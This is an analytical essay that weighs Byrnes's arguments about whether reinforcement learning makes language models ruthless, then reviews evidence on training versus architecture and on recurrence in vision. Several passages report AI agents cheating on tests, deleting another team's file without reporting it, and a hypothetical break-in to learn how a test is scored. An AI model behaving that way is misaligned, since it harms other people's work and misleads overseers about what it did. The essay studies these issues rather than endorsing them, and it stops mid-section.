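When the next word in a pretraining text is "red", training makes a language model more likely to output "red" in that context. The model's prediction is also its action. A person who hears somebody say "red" learns to expect a sound, but to say the word she has to send commands to her larynx and tongue, and no simple rule converts the expected sound into those commands. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes concludes that brains don't learn by true imitation at all. People copy others when they want to, and he traces that desire to reward. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

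Byrnes also imagines seeing someone stand in line for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that the line leads to ice cream and that nobody objects to people standing in it, but she joins only if she already wants ice cream. A brain-like AGI without social rewards would learn all of human culture this way, as facts about what people do, without wanting to do the same.

Language models learn human habits along with human skills, and Byrnes thinks this is why today's models seem mostly nice. He doesn't suspect most of them of secretly plotting, though he grants that they don't always generalize as people would and that their training data includes plenty of fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic, has compared a language model to an actress who can play a kind woman without being one. Byrnes thinks the comparison wrongly assumes that a pretrained model separates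 predicting from acting, as humans do.

Developers don't stop at pretraining, however. They also use reinforcement learning, first to make the model helpful and then to make it better at tasks with checkable answers. To show how little this adds, Byrnes makes up some figures for a hard proof. A model with random weights might produce the proof with a probability of $10^{-50}$, a pretrained model with a probability of 0.1%, and a fully trained one with a probability of 30%. Measured in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability, pretraining and reinforcement learning would contribute

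$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8.$$

Pretraining would account for about 95% of the total (Byrnes himself speaks of 99%). But eight bits are enough to change a model's character. If a pretrained model cheats in one attempt out of 300, and only the attempts that cheat earn a reward on some difficult task, about eight bits of selection would make cheating the model's normal behavior.

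### Two routes to superintelligence

Byrnes argues that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never reach superintelligence, and developers will eventually build it with another kind of AI that relies on search. Anyone who does get language models that far, he argues, will do it by making them rely on search too, and the models will lose their restraint in the process. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, but thinks this makes little difference to the danger.

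Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views Byrnes criticizes, writes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that a system like MuZero would probably use language models as components, and that many current safety techniques would transfer to it. Such a system would get some of its abilities from imitation and some from search, and Byrnes's argument doesn't cover how the two would combine.

Byrnes sets a very high bar for superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore, for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a comparable position invented everything from writing to the modern economy, with roughly the same brains they had in 30,000 BC. He doesn't believe that language models could do the same, because the new knowledge would have to be stored in their context, the text they are currently working with,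 and not in their weights. He compares this to asking a relay of people who have never heard of linear algebra to invent it in one-hour shifts. An hour is too short to get used to matrices and eigenvectors, however good the notes they leave each other, so nobody ever adds anything new.

### Mathematics as a test of imitation

Since Byrnes published the argument in February 2026, language models have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One concerned Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a structure must be before a certain pattern has to appear in it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime. But he didn't think the models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics,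 because, given their speed, they would then have produced far more results.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 370 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Before that, an internal OpenAI model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. This was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

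The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all of the infinitely many "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, took longer. The function governs how the prime numbers are distributed. An Anthropic employee challenged an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%. Then on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib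 communities certified that the statement and proof were correct.

Language models can do more than rearrange what people have written. Byrnes says he never believed otherwise, and that the models clearly have deep knowledge. He claims that they can't keep inventing one field after another without people, and the Riemann proof is weak evidence against that. According to a number theorist whose comments Torres relays, the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge also spent months guiding the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The October results are stronger evidence against Byrnes's claim, since a single prompt leaves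 little room for guidance. Even so, people chose the problems and had already invented the concepts needed to state them.

The size of the Riemann proof also bears on the linear algebra example. Byrnes thinks that language models struggle with large bodies of connected ideas that are new to them. The proof is 17 million lines long, though that may not make it a large body of connected new ideas. Mathematics may also be an unusually easy case, because once Lean has accepted a lemma, a model can cite its one-line statement without having to remember the proof. Lean also rejects faulty steps, so mistakes don't accumulate as Byrnes expects them to in a sealed box. Fields like economics and biology have no program that can check a theory, so it is unclear what would take Lean's place there.

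It is also unclear whether these results came from imitation. Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because its answers can be checked. If reinforcement learning took the models past human mathematicians, the results don't count against Byrnes's doubts about pure imitation. They fit the other possibility he describes, in which a language model gets beyond human knowledge by relying more on search. We would then need to know whether the models also became more ruthless.

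### Does more reinforcement learning bring ruthlessness?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes sorts a pretrained model's behavior into three kinds: nice behavior that stays nice, nice behavior that turns to betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, such as rudeness or nonsense. Suppose, for illustration, that these make up 57%, 3% and 40% of its behavior. Training on human feedback removes most of the rudeness and nonsense. The two kinds of nice behavior look the same to the person giving the feedback, so the ratio between them stays at 95% to 5%. Training on checkable tasks then rewards whatever succeeds. Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share, and he cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors did.

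Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers give up some trustworthiness to gain competence. They can reduce the loss of trustworthiness, for example by fixing faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Byrnes doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

A single incident could settle little. Suppose a company tests the hacking skills of its AI agents, and the agents break into another company's systems to find out how the test is scored. We would expect something close to this from agents that training had pushed toward success by any means.

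The break-in alone wouldn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, however. Someone would have to compare versions of the same model with more and less of this training in the same situation. A test that calls for hacking would also be a poor guide to how the agents would behave in other jobs, such as bookkeeping. And curiosity about a scoring system, however alarming the methods, is a much narrower motive than the indifference to human life that Byrnes predicts for superintelligence. Such a break-in would give moderate support to his claim that search erodes restraint, but very little to his claim that the erosion leads to such indifference.

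### Whether human-like aims would last

Many of Byrnes's critics accept that future language models will pursue goals more forcefully but question whether those goals would be inhuman. A model that starts by imitating people might learn to plan and persist like a good scientist or entrepreneur while keeping ordinary scruples. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought it more than 50% likely that training a model to have a good character, and continuing that training as it learns, would be enough. The commenter argued that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values.

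Byrnes replies that the influence of pretraining would weaken. A system that invents new fields for centuries has to keep changing its weights, until nearly everything it knows comes from its own discoveries. There has to be some criterion for which discoveries to keep. If the criterion is whether they lead to good results by some measure, that measure is in effect an objective, and it will increasingly shape the system as the influence of the human text declines.

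A simple formula shows where the two sides part. Let $D$ be the amount the system learned in pretraining, $r$ the amount it learns in each later year, and $c$ the fraction of this later learning that trainers devote to good character. If pretraining counts entirely in favor of good character, the favorable share of everything the system has learned after $t$ years is

$$\frac{D + c\,r\,t}{D + r\,t}.$$

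Without character training, $c$ is zero and the share shrinks toward zero, as Byrnes says. If $c$ is 10%, the share never falls below 10%. If $r$ equals $D$, the share after nine years would be 10% without character training and 19% with it.

The share of learning devoted to character can differ from how much influence that training has, though. Ten percent might be enough if good character rarely conflicted with the objective, but useless if the system could satisfy its character trainers by appearing good. Byrnes expects the latter, because a judge can reward only the conduct it sees. His critics would have a stronger case if trainers could also check the system's reasoning, or if its existing values made it want to pass the test honestly.

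Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model by reinforcement learning alone and ended up with something that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a language model still behaved well after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. Developers have little reason to skip pretraining, but they could reach that much reinforcement learning just by continuing to train reasoning models.

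## The case that training matters more than architecture

Mineault and colleagues disagree with Byrnes about brain-like AI, but both put more weight on rewards and learning than on wiring. A stronger third view is that a system's data and training signal predict its behavior better than its architecture does. If so, networks trained on the same data toward the same objective should behave much alike even if their architectures differ, and a single architecture should behave differently when trained differently. Adding feedback connections to a language model would then affect its behavior much less than changing its rewards.

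### What the data leaves open

A small calculation shows why training might swamp architecture. Imagine two robots learning to fetch cups in the red-cup kitchen. The first has wiring that favors color, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it learns "fetch the red thing". The second has wiring that favors shape, and its odds are 1 to 9. The engineers then add $n$ trials with a blue cup and a red ball. If each of these counts against "fetch the red thing" by a factor of ten, then

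$$\text{final odds} = \text{odds from the wiring} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{n}.$$

With no such trials, one robot has a 90% chance of learning the wrong goal and the other has a 10% chance. After two trials, those chances fall to about 8% and 0.1%, and both robots will very probably bring cups. Language models learn from trillions of tokens, so their data settles an enormous number of questions like this one.

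But if two goals lead to the same behavior in every training trial, the architecture still determines which one the system learns. Training can't distinguish between such goals in many of the situations that worry safety researchers, because nobody can safely train an agent on real chances to seize control of the servers it runs on.

### Vision networks with different wiring

Much of the evidence comes from vision, where researchers score networks on their similarity to the brain. Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that vastly different architectures can match brain activity about equally well. According to a summary in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), the most consistent determinant of the score was the variety of a network's "visual diet", the images it learned from. An earlier study, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial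 Models* (Conwell and colleagues, 2021), compared 72 networks with 16 regions of the human visual system. It made very little difference to the match whether a network used convolution, an operation that applies the same small filter all over an image, but the training task had clear effects.

CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to pair images with captions, is a natural test of whether training matters more than architecture. Its convolutional and transformer versions learned from the same kind of data, about 400 million images with text. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos, and both versions of CLIP were among the best matches.

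*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. Among 64 networks trained on the same images, architecture had no significant effect on how closely a network's representations (the patterns of activity that stand for its inputs) resembled those of other networks. Among 25 networks with the same architecture, the training task had a clear effect on this resemblance.

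*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) suggests which images are good training data for models of the visual area V4. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object, predicted V4 activity in macaques better than networks trained on indoor scenes. This held for every architecture in the ImageNet group, including CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections.

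*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared 19 architectures trained on one task, and one architecture trained on nine tasks. The dimensions of each network that best matched the brain were the ones nearly all the networks had learned. Fewer than ten of these shared dimensions preserved most of a network's similarity to the brain. Learning from natural images apparently leads very different systems to the same few dimensions, and this may be true of the visual cortex too.

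These results support the training view, but most of them mainly compare convolutional networks with transformers, both of which process an image in a single forward pass, so they provide little evidence about the cortex's feedback. Even *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025), which varied architecture, training recipe and data separately across a family of models, used only vision transformers. How much a factor seems to matter depends on how far the experimenters vary it, and switching from one feedforward design to another may be a small change compared with replacing household interiors with a thousand kinds of object in the training data.

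Networks with equal brain-similarity scores can also differ in ways the usual measures are too coarse to detect. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) found that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data organized their middle layers very differently, even when they predicted brain activity about equally well. This is further evidence that training matters, but it also means that two architectures with equal scores may work differently.

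### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a type of recurrent language model that reads text while updating a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form, each layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$ and $h_t$ is the summary, or state. $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the input and control how much of the old summary the layer keeps and what it adds. A transformer can look up any earlier token through attention, but a Mamba layer has to rely mainly on its summary. The loop runs within each layer, so Mamba has something like the cortex's local recurrence but no feedback from higher layers to lower ones.

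In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (October 2026) compared a Mamba model with four transformers from different organizations, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters. For each of 160 short texts, they found which of the other 159 each model represented most similarly. They then counted how often the result was the same for two models, which would happen by chance 0.6% of the time.

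| Average over pairs of models | First set of texts | Second set of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers, final layer | 38.8% | 47.4% |
| Mamba and a transformer, final layer | 23.0% | 30.6% |
| Gap at the final layer | 15.8 points | 16.8 points |
| Gap three quarters of the way up | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |

Even Mamba's weakest match was at least 35 times the chance level, so Mamba and transformers share a good deal of structure. Gabriel and colleagues also fitted 20 linear maps that translate one model's activity into another's. The most accurate, at 97%, was between Mamba and a transformer. The researchers suggest that Mamba holds compatible information, but rotated or scaled differently.

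The near-disappearance of the gap in the middle layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transformers also resemble each other less there. The final-layer result is modest evidence against the view that training data matters more than architecture. Mamba and one of the transformers, Pythia, were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, yet all four pairs that included Mamba matched less well than any pair of transformers, including pairs trained on different data. On this measure, architecture predicted similarity better than the choice of text collection did. The evidence is only modest because the models were small and the method of averaging each model's activity may have understated Mamba's similarity to the transformers.

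A September 2026 comparison seems at first to favor that view much more strongly. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of "features" that ideally each stand for one concept. They ran a small Mamba model and a small Pythia model on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they looked for the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens, and scored the overlap as

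$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on which both features are active}}{\text{tokens on which at least one is active}}.$$

Researchers classed 99.98% of Mamba's features as having a strong counterpart in Pythia and concluded that the structure of language shapes a model's concepts more than the model's architecture does.

But Nagaraj and colleagues call an overlap "strong" if it is above 0.35, a cut-off they took from the range of scores they observed. The best score was only 0.41, which two features each active on 100 tokens would reach by sharing about 58 of them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no chance baseline to compare the scores with. Each Mamba feature also had 32,768 candidates to match with, which makes a fairly high best score easier to get by luck. The study gives little support to the claim that the two models learned the same concepts.

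### Which methods and findings carry over

If architecture mattered little, tools for inspecting transformers should also work on recurrent models. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports trying three such tools on the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV, mostly with success. One tool reads a provisional guess at the next token from each layer. Another, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activity to make some behavior more or less likely. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text collection.

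The third test by Paulo and colleagues bears most directly on alignment. They gave a recurrent model and a transformer extra training to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, using only the Alice prompts. On hard questions in Bob prompts, the better probes still ranked true answers above false ones more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same extra training had taught both architectures to give wrong answers on cue, and the same kind of probe could often identify the true answers in both.

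Other findings do not carry over between architectures. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's performance suffers without each layer, and how much each layer changes when the model learns a new task. In every transformer tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the early layers were the most necessary and the late layers changed the most. In Mamba-style models, the layers that changed most tended to be among the more necessary ones.

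The split also appears inside a single model, Zamba2, which mixes attention blocks with Mamba blocks. The attention blocks make up 16.7% of its layers. They absorbed 36.3% of the changes from new learning but accounted for only 10.4% of the performance the model lost when the researchers bypassed layers one at a time. Both types of block went through the same training, so the difference comes from their architecture, not from different training data.

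The difference between transformers and Mamba-style models also affects forgetting. When transformers learned two tasks in sequence using their most changeable layers, they forgot more of the first task than when they used their least changeable ones. In Mamba-style models, the choice of layers made no significant difference. Developers usually add safety training after pretraining and often train the model further afterward, so architecture might affect how well the safety training lasts. That is a guess, because Abbes and colleagues measured how well models still predicted text from the first task, not whether they still refused dangerous requests.

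### Cheating rates in current models

Behavior also varies widely among models in current use. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

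The tracker shows that being a large language model doesn't determine a system's rate of cheating, but it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from training and how much from architecture. The models may differ in architecture, which the companies don't fully disclose. Part of GPT-6 Astra may be looped, as Kahn reported. If GPT-6.2 Astra is too, the model with the lowest cheating rate also has an unusual architecture, and the evidence would support crediting the loops just as much as crediting training. The models also differ in size and safeguards, which could also affect their rates.

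A model's cheating rate also depends on its situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, and had no earlier submissions from teammates to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Neither architecture nor training can explain this difference of 61 percentage points, because the models were the same. The difference is nearly as large as the whole range on Gray Swan's tracker, so any comparison of architectures would have to test them in identical situations.

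Cheating is also widespread. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. This fits the idea that cheating comes from a training method the models share, reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. But most leading models probably have broadly similar architectures too, so we can't tell from this whether training or architecture is responsible.

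### From shared representations to shared behavior

Most of the evidence for the training view concerns what networks represent, and inferring what they do from that is a large step. In the Alice and Bob experiment, for example, the model's activity carried information about the right answer in both kinds of prompt, but the model gave that answer in only one. Similarly, two coding agents could have nearly identical representations of a task, including the fact that its test is easy to cheat, yet one might fix the program while the other cheats.

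Similarity scores might miss the difference between those agents. *Representation Biases* (2026) describes how some features account for much more of a network's activity than others, for reasons such as how simple or common they are, so the strongest features aren't necessarily the most important. A feature that represents whether anyone is checking the work might determine whether an agent cheats even if it makes up a tiny part of the agent's activity, so two models that differ on that feature could still score as very similar.

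Results from language models trained on similar text also may not generalize to reinforcement learning. Imitative learning supplies a correct answer at every token, which leaves little room for architecture to affect the result. In reinforcement learning, a system's own actions determine much of the data it learns from. Suppose a recurrent agent and a feedforward agent start with slightly different habits, and the recurrent one happens to try editing the test file first. If this earns a reward, the agent will do it more often and soon have very different experience to learn from. A small initial difference could grow in this way, but comparisons of Mamba and Pythia can't show whether it would, because both models learned from fixed collections of text.

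Architecture can also affect how a system is trained. Transformers displaced older recurrent networks partly because they can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Mamba and RWKV can too, but only because their designers restricted the kind of recurrence they use. A network with cortex-like feedback might be too slow to train on trillions of tokens. If its developers therefore gave it less data or relied more on reinforcement learning, any resulting change in its behavior would come directly from its training and indirectly from its architecture.

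### Results that would count against the view

Controlled tests in which looping alone changes how a model generalizes are evidence that architecture makes some difference. They are weaker evidence against the claim that training matters more, especially when they measure skill and not goals. Stronger evidence against that claim would be feedforward and recurrent agents that had the same training but reliably pursued different goals in new situations, even after the trainers made the data more varied. In the kitchen example, the color-favoring robots would still bring the ball after dozens of trials with blue cups.

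Researchers could also give a transformer and a recurrent model the same safety training, then train both further on unrelated tasks. If one reliably stopped behaving safely much sooner than the other, developers would have a reason to care about architecture regardless of the similarity scores. In another test, a team could take two copies of an open model, change the architecture in one and the rewards in the other, retrain both, and compare how often they cheat on identical tasks. If the training view is right, changing the rewards will usually shift the cheating rate more.

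In the two largest transformers that Abbes and colleagues tested, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the separation between necessary and changeable layers had almost disappeared. If other architectural differences also shrink with size, the training view will fit the most capable systems best. The view would be hard to defend if differences in goals or honesty grew as models got larger.

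## What recurrence and feedback do for vision

Most of the vision studies that suggest that training matters more than architecture compare feedforward networks with each other, so they can't show what the cortex's recurrent and feedback connections contribute. Neuroscientists have studied this mainly through object recognition, because they can show the same picture to a monkey and an artificial network and examine the activity inside both.

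*Beyond core object recognition* cites earlier studies that found a single feedforward sweep largely accounts for rapid recognition under ordinary conditions. These findings were a good reason to think that recognition hardly needs recurrence or feedback.

### Images that monkeys solve and AlexNet doesn't

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits*, set out to disprove this view. They reasoned that the brain might be using its loops for images that are easy for primates but hard for a feedforward network, so they looked for such images instead of guessing in advance which ones would need recurrence.

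The network was AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012. The team collected 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes. Some were photographs, and others showed computer-generated objects on cluttered backgrounds. In some images, part of the object was missing or covered. Two macaques saw each image for a tenth of a second, then were shown two objects and looked toward the one they had seen. Eighty-eight people did a similar task online.

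The researchers scored the monkeys and AlexNet on each image with $d'$, a measure of how well an observer tells two things apart. A score of 0 means guessing. For an observer with no bias toward either answer, 1.5 means about 77% correct and 3 means about 93%. An image counted as a "challenge" image if the monkeys beat AlexNet by at least 1.5, and as a "control" image if their scores were within 0.4 of each other. The researchers saw no obvious visual difference between the two groups of images.

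They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway. For every 10-millisecond window after an image appeared, they trained a simple classifier to name the object from the IT activity in that window. An image's "solution time" was the moment the classifier became as accurate as the monkeys.

| | Control images | Challenge images |
|---|---|---|
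| Number of images | 149 | 266 |
| Share that IT activity solved | about 97% | about 91% |
| Median solution time | 115 ms | 145 ms |

The 30-millisecond delay is what we would expect if the challenge images needed extra processing, but it could also have more mundane causes. Late-arriving signals don't explain it, because IT neurons began responding to both groups of images within a fifth of a millisecond of each other. When the researchers equalized contrast and similar properties across the two groups, a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained. The delay also appeared when the monkeys had no task to do while viewing the images, and in other monkeys that had never learned the task.

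AlexNet's internal activity predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% later, when the solutions to many challenge images were emerging. AlexNet thus seems to model the first sweep through the visual system fairly well, but later processing poorly.

In a further test, the team showed a scrambled pattern, or "mask", immediately after each image. The mask is thought to interrupt recurrent processing without affecting the first sweep. When the image was shown for 67 milliseconds before the mask, performance was about 0.8 $d'$ units lower on challenge images than on control images. The difference disappeared when the image was shown for 267 milliseconds, which gives recurrent processing time to finish.

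### Switching off part of the prefrontal cortex

A delay suggests extra processing but doesn't show where it happens. Kar and colleagues estimated that 30 milliseconds is enough time for at least two more stages of processing. The signals could be circulating within IT, coming back up from lower visual areas, or arriving from regions beyond IT.

Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, tested one of those regions directly. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex lies toward the front of the brain and exchanges signals with IT. They inactivated parts of it with a drug while monkeys identified objects, and recorded from IT at the same time. IT's representation of the objects got worse from about 150 milliseconds onward, and the monkeys made more mistakes on images whose objects IT normally represents late. The IT activity and the monkeys' behavior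 became more like those of feedforward models.

This is stronger evidence than the delay, because the researchers intervened in the circuit. But a monkey with part of its prefrontal cortex switched off may also pay less attention, and inattention could do the most harm on images that take longest to solve. Wehrheim and Kar (2026), in *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral Stream*, followed up by recording from 437 IT neurons and 234 prefrontal neurons at once. Prefrontal activity accounted for about 10% of IT responses, and for markedly more on late-solved images. Statistically removing that part of the IT signal made it harder to identify the object from the rest, again mostly for late-solved images. The prefrontal cortex apparently helps to produce the answer as well as reading it from IT.

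### Three steps or three layers

Some feedforward networks can solve some of these images, even if the brain needs loops to do so. Kar and colleagues tested four networks with more than 20 layers, which failed on fewer images than AlexNet did. These networks also predicted late IT responses better than the eight-layer ones, by 5.8 percentage points of explained variation. IT took even longer to solve the images that the deeper networks still failed on. CORnet, a recurrent network with only four main stages, also predicted the late responses better than the eight-layer networks.

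Unrolling explains how extra layers could do the work of loops. Take a single recurrent layer that looks at an unchanging image $x$ for three steps. At each step it combines the image with its own previous output:

$$h_t = f(Wx + Uh_{t-1}), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

$W$ holds the strengths of the connections from the image, $U$ those of the loops within the layer, and $f$ is a simple function that here sets negative numbers to zero. Written out in full, the output after three steps is

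$$h_3 = f\big(Wx + U f(Wx + U f(Wx))\big).$$

Suppose the layer has one unit for the rim of a cup and one for its handle, and a book hides the handle. The image gives the rim unit an input of 1 and the handle unit an input of 0. Because rims and handles usually occur together, each unit also sends half of its activity to the other.

| Step | Rim unit | Handle unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
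| 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The layer has partly filled in the missing handle, which in turn has strengthened the rim. Three stacked feedforward layers would produce exactly the same numbers if the second and third also received the original image and all three used the same $W$ and $U$. Engineers call such weights "tied".

They could also untie the weights and let each layer learn its own. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that this gives a more general network, with the recurrent one as a special case. But the untied network needs more weights. With 1,000 units and an image of 1,000 numbers, $W$ and $U$ contain a million weights each, so the recurrent layer has two million. The untied three-layer stack has five million (its first layer needs no $U$). A fourth step would add two million to the stack and none to the recurrent layer.

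Kar and colleagues suspect that engineers were unintentionally approximating recurrent networks when they added more layers. This weakens any argument that the brain's loops produce a special kind of behavior. Compared with primates, AlexNet may just have too few processing steps, and today's large models have many more layers.

The substitution isn't perfect, though. Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that recurrent networks matched late responses in V4 and IT better than even the deepest feedforward networks they tried. Part of this advantage comes from their method, which used the same formula at every time point to translate a network's activity into predicted neural responses. A feedforward network's activity switches on and off with the image, so with a fixed formula it can't predict responses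 that outlast the image, however good its features are.

The team's attempts to build a good recurrent network show that a network's performance is hard to predict just from the fact that it is recurrent. Adding standard recurrent circuits to a six-layer network barely helped. The resulting network did no better than a control with the same number of parameters that ran for only a few steps, and making the original network wider or deeper helped more. The team then designed a circuit that controls how much new input it lets in at each step, and ran an automated search over thousands of ways to wire up the loops. A typical network from late in the search had about 75% as many parameters as ResNet-34, a feedforward network with almost twice as many layers, and was nearly as accurate.

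Nayebi and colleagues also found that, among accurate recurrent networks, those with the fewest units tended to match the monkey data best. They conclude that loops let the brain do the work of a deep network within a limited space. If that is the main reason the cortex has loops, they address a space limit that constrains data centers much less.

### What the loops change in people

Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) studied what recurrent processing adds to human vision in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*. They showed people 24 photographs of everyday objects, each followed by a mask after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. The early mask should interrupt recurrent processing, while the late one should leave most of it intact. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 people for precise timing and scanned the brains of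 27 for precise location.

The two conditions began to differ at around 100 milliseconds in early visual areas. In the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to whole objects, they differed most at around 175 and 300 milliseconds. A classifier trained to recognize objects from brain activity in one condition did much worse in the other, so the mask had done more than weaken the signal.

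To find out what kind of information had changed, Xie and colleagues compared activity in the object region with the layers of AlexNet, whose early layers respond to simple features like edges and whose last layers respond to whole categories. The activity most resembled AlexNet's fourth layer with the early mask and its eighth and last layer with the late mask. Recurrent processing apparently moved the region from moderately complex features to more abstract ones. Adding layers to a feedforward network has a similar effect, so this result fits the idea that the brain processes input repeatedly over time instead of passing it through more layers.

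The study does not show whether the loops create abstract features or only amplify weak ones from the first sweep. It also did not link the change to recognition. People still chose correctly about 79% of the time with the early mask, compared with 88% with the late one, so much of the information they needed was available without the full recurrent response.

### Do recurrent networks make human mistakes?

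Two systems can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, which matters to anyone who hopes that brain-like AI will fail in familiar ways. Maniquet and colleagues, whose 15 networks differed in accuracy mainly because of their size, also compared the networks' errors with those of 218 people. The pictures showed eight kinds of object, such as cats, buses and fire hydrants, and the researchers cluttered, scrambled or partly hid the objects in 16 ways. Masks reduced people's accuracy on the hard versions but not significantly on the easy ones, which suggests that people did use recurrent processing for the hard ones.

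Even so, the recurrent networks weren't especially human-like. VGG16, a large feedforward network, best matched people on which versions were hard. In both families of networks, those with more recurrent connections made less human-like confusions, such as how often they took a tree for a building, than the simple feedforward network they were based on. Among the nine recurrent networks, larger ones matched people less well (a correlation of −0.84), but the six feedforward networks showed no such trend.

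Nine networks are too few to separate the effect of loops from the effect of size, since the larger recurrent networks often had more kinds of loop. The networks were also trained mostly on ordinary photographs, which may have given them little reason to use the loops as a brain would. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding a cortical feature produces cortical behavior. A company that added feedback to its robot's vision to make its mistakes more predictable might make them less so.

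### Noise and corrupted images

Recurrence could still make networks more robust, whether or not their mistakes look human. Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, built networks that send their high-level output back to the input and process the image again, five times in all. The design borrows from predictive coding, in which feedback carries predictions. On small versions of ImageNet photographs with random noise added, the results were:

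| | Feedforward | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Strongest noise | 26.0% | 27.8% |

Feedback made Calhas and Oliveira's network better at the task, but noise removed most of that advantage. They call the feedback network more robust because it stayed ahead at every noise level, but it lost 14 percentage points between no noise and the strongest noise, while the feedforward network lost only 10. The networks had trained on noise of the same strength, so the test doesn't show how they would perform on unfamiliar noise. The feedback network also did about five times as much processing per image.

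For medical images, the researchers used a better control, a copy of the feedback network with the same parameters and number of passes but with the feedback signal set to zero after the first pass. They trained both networks on clean retinal images and tested them on images with eight kinds of corruption. The scores below are for four of these, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

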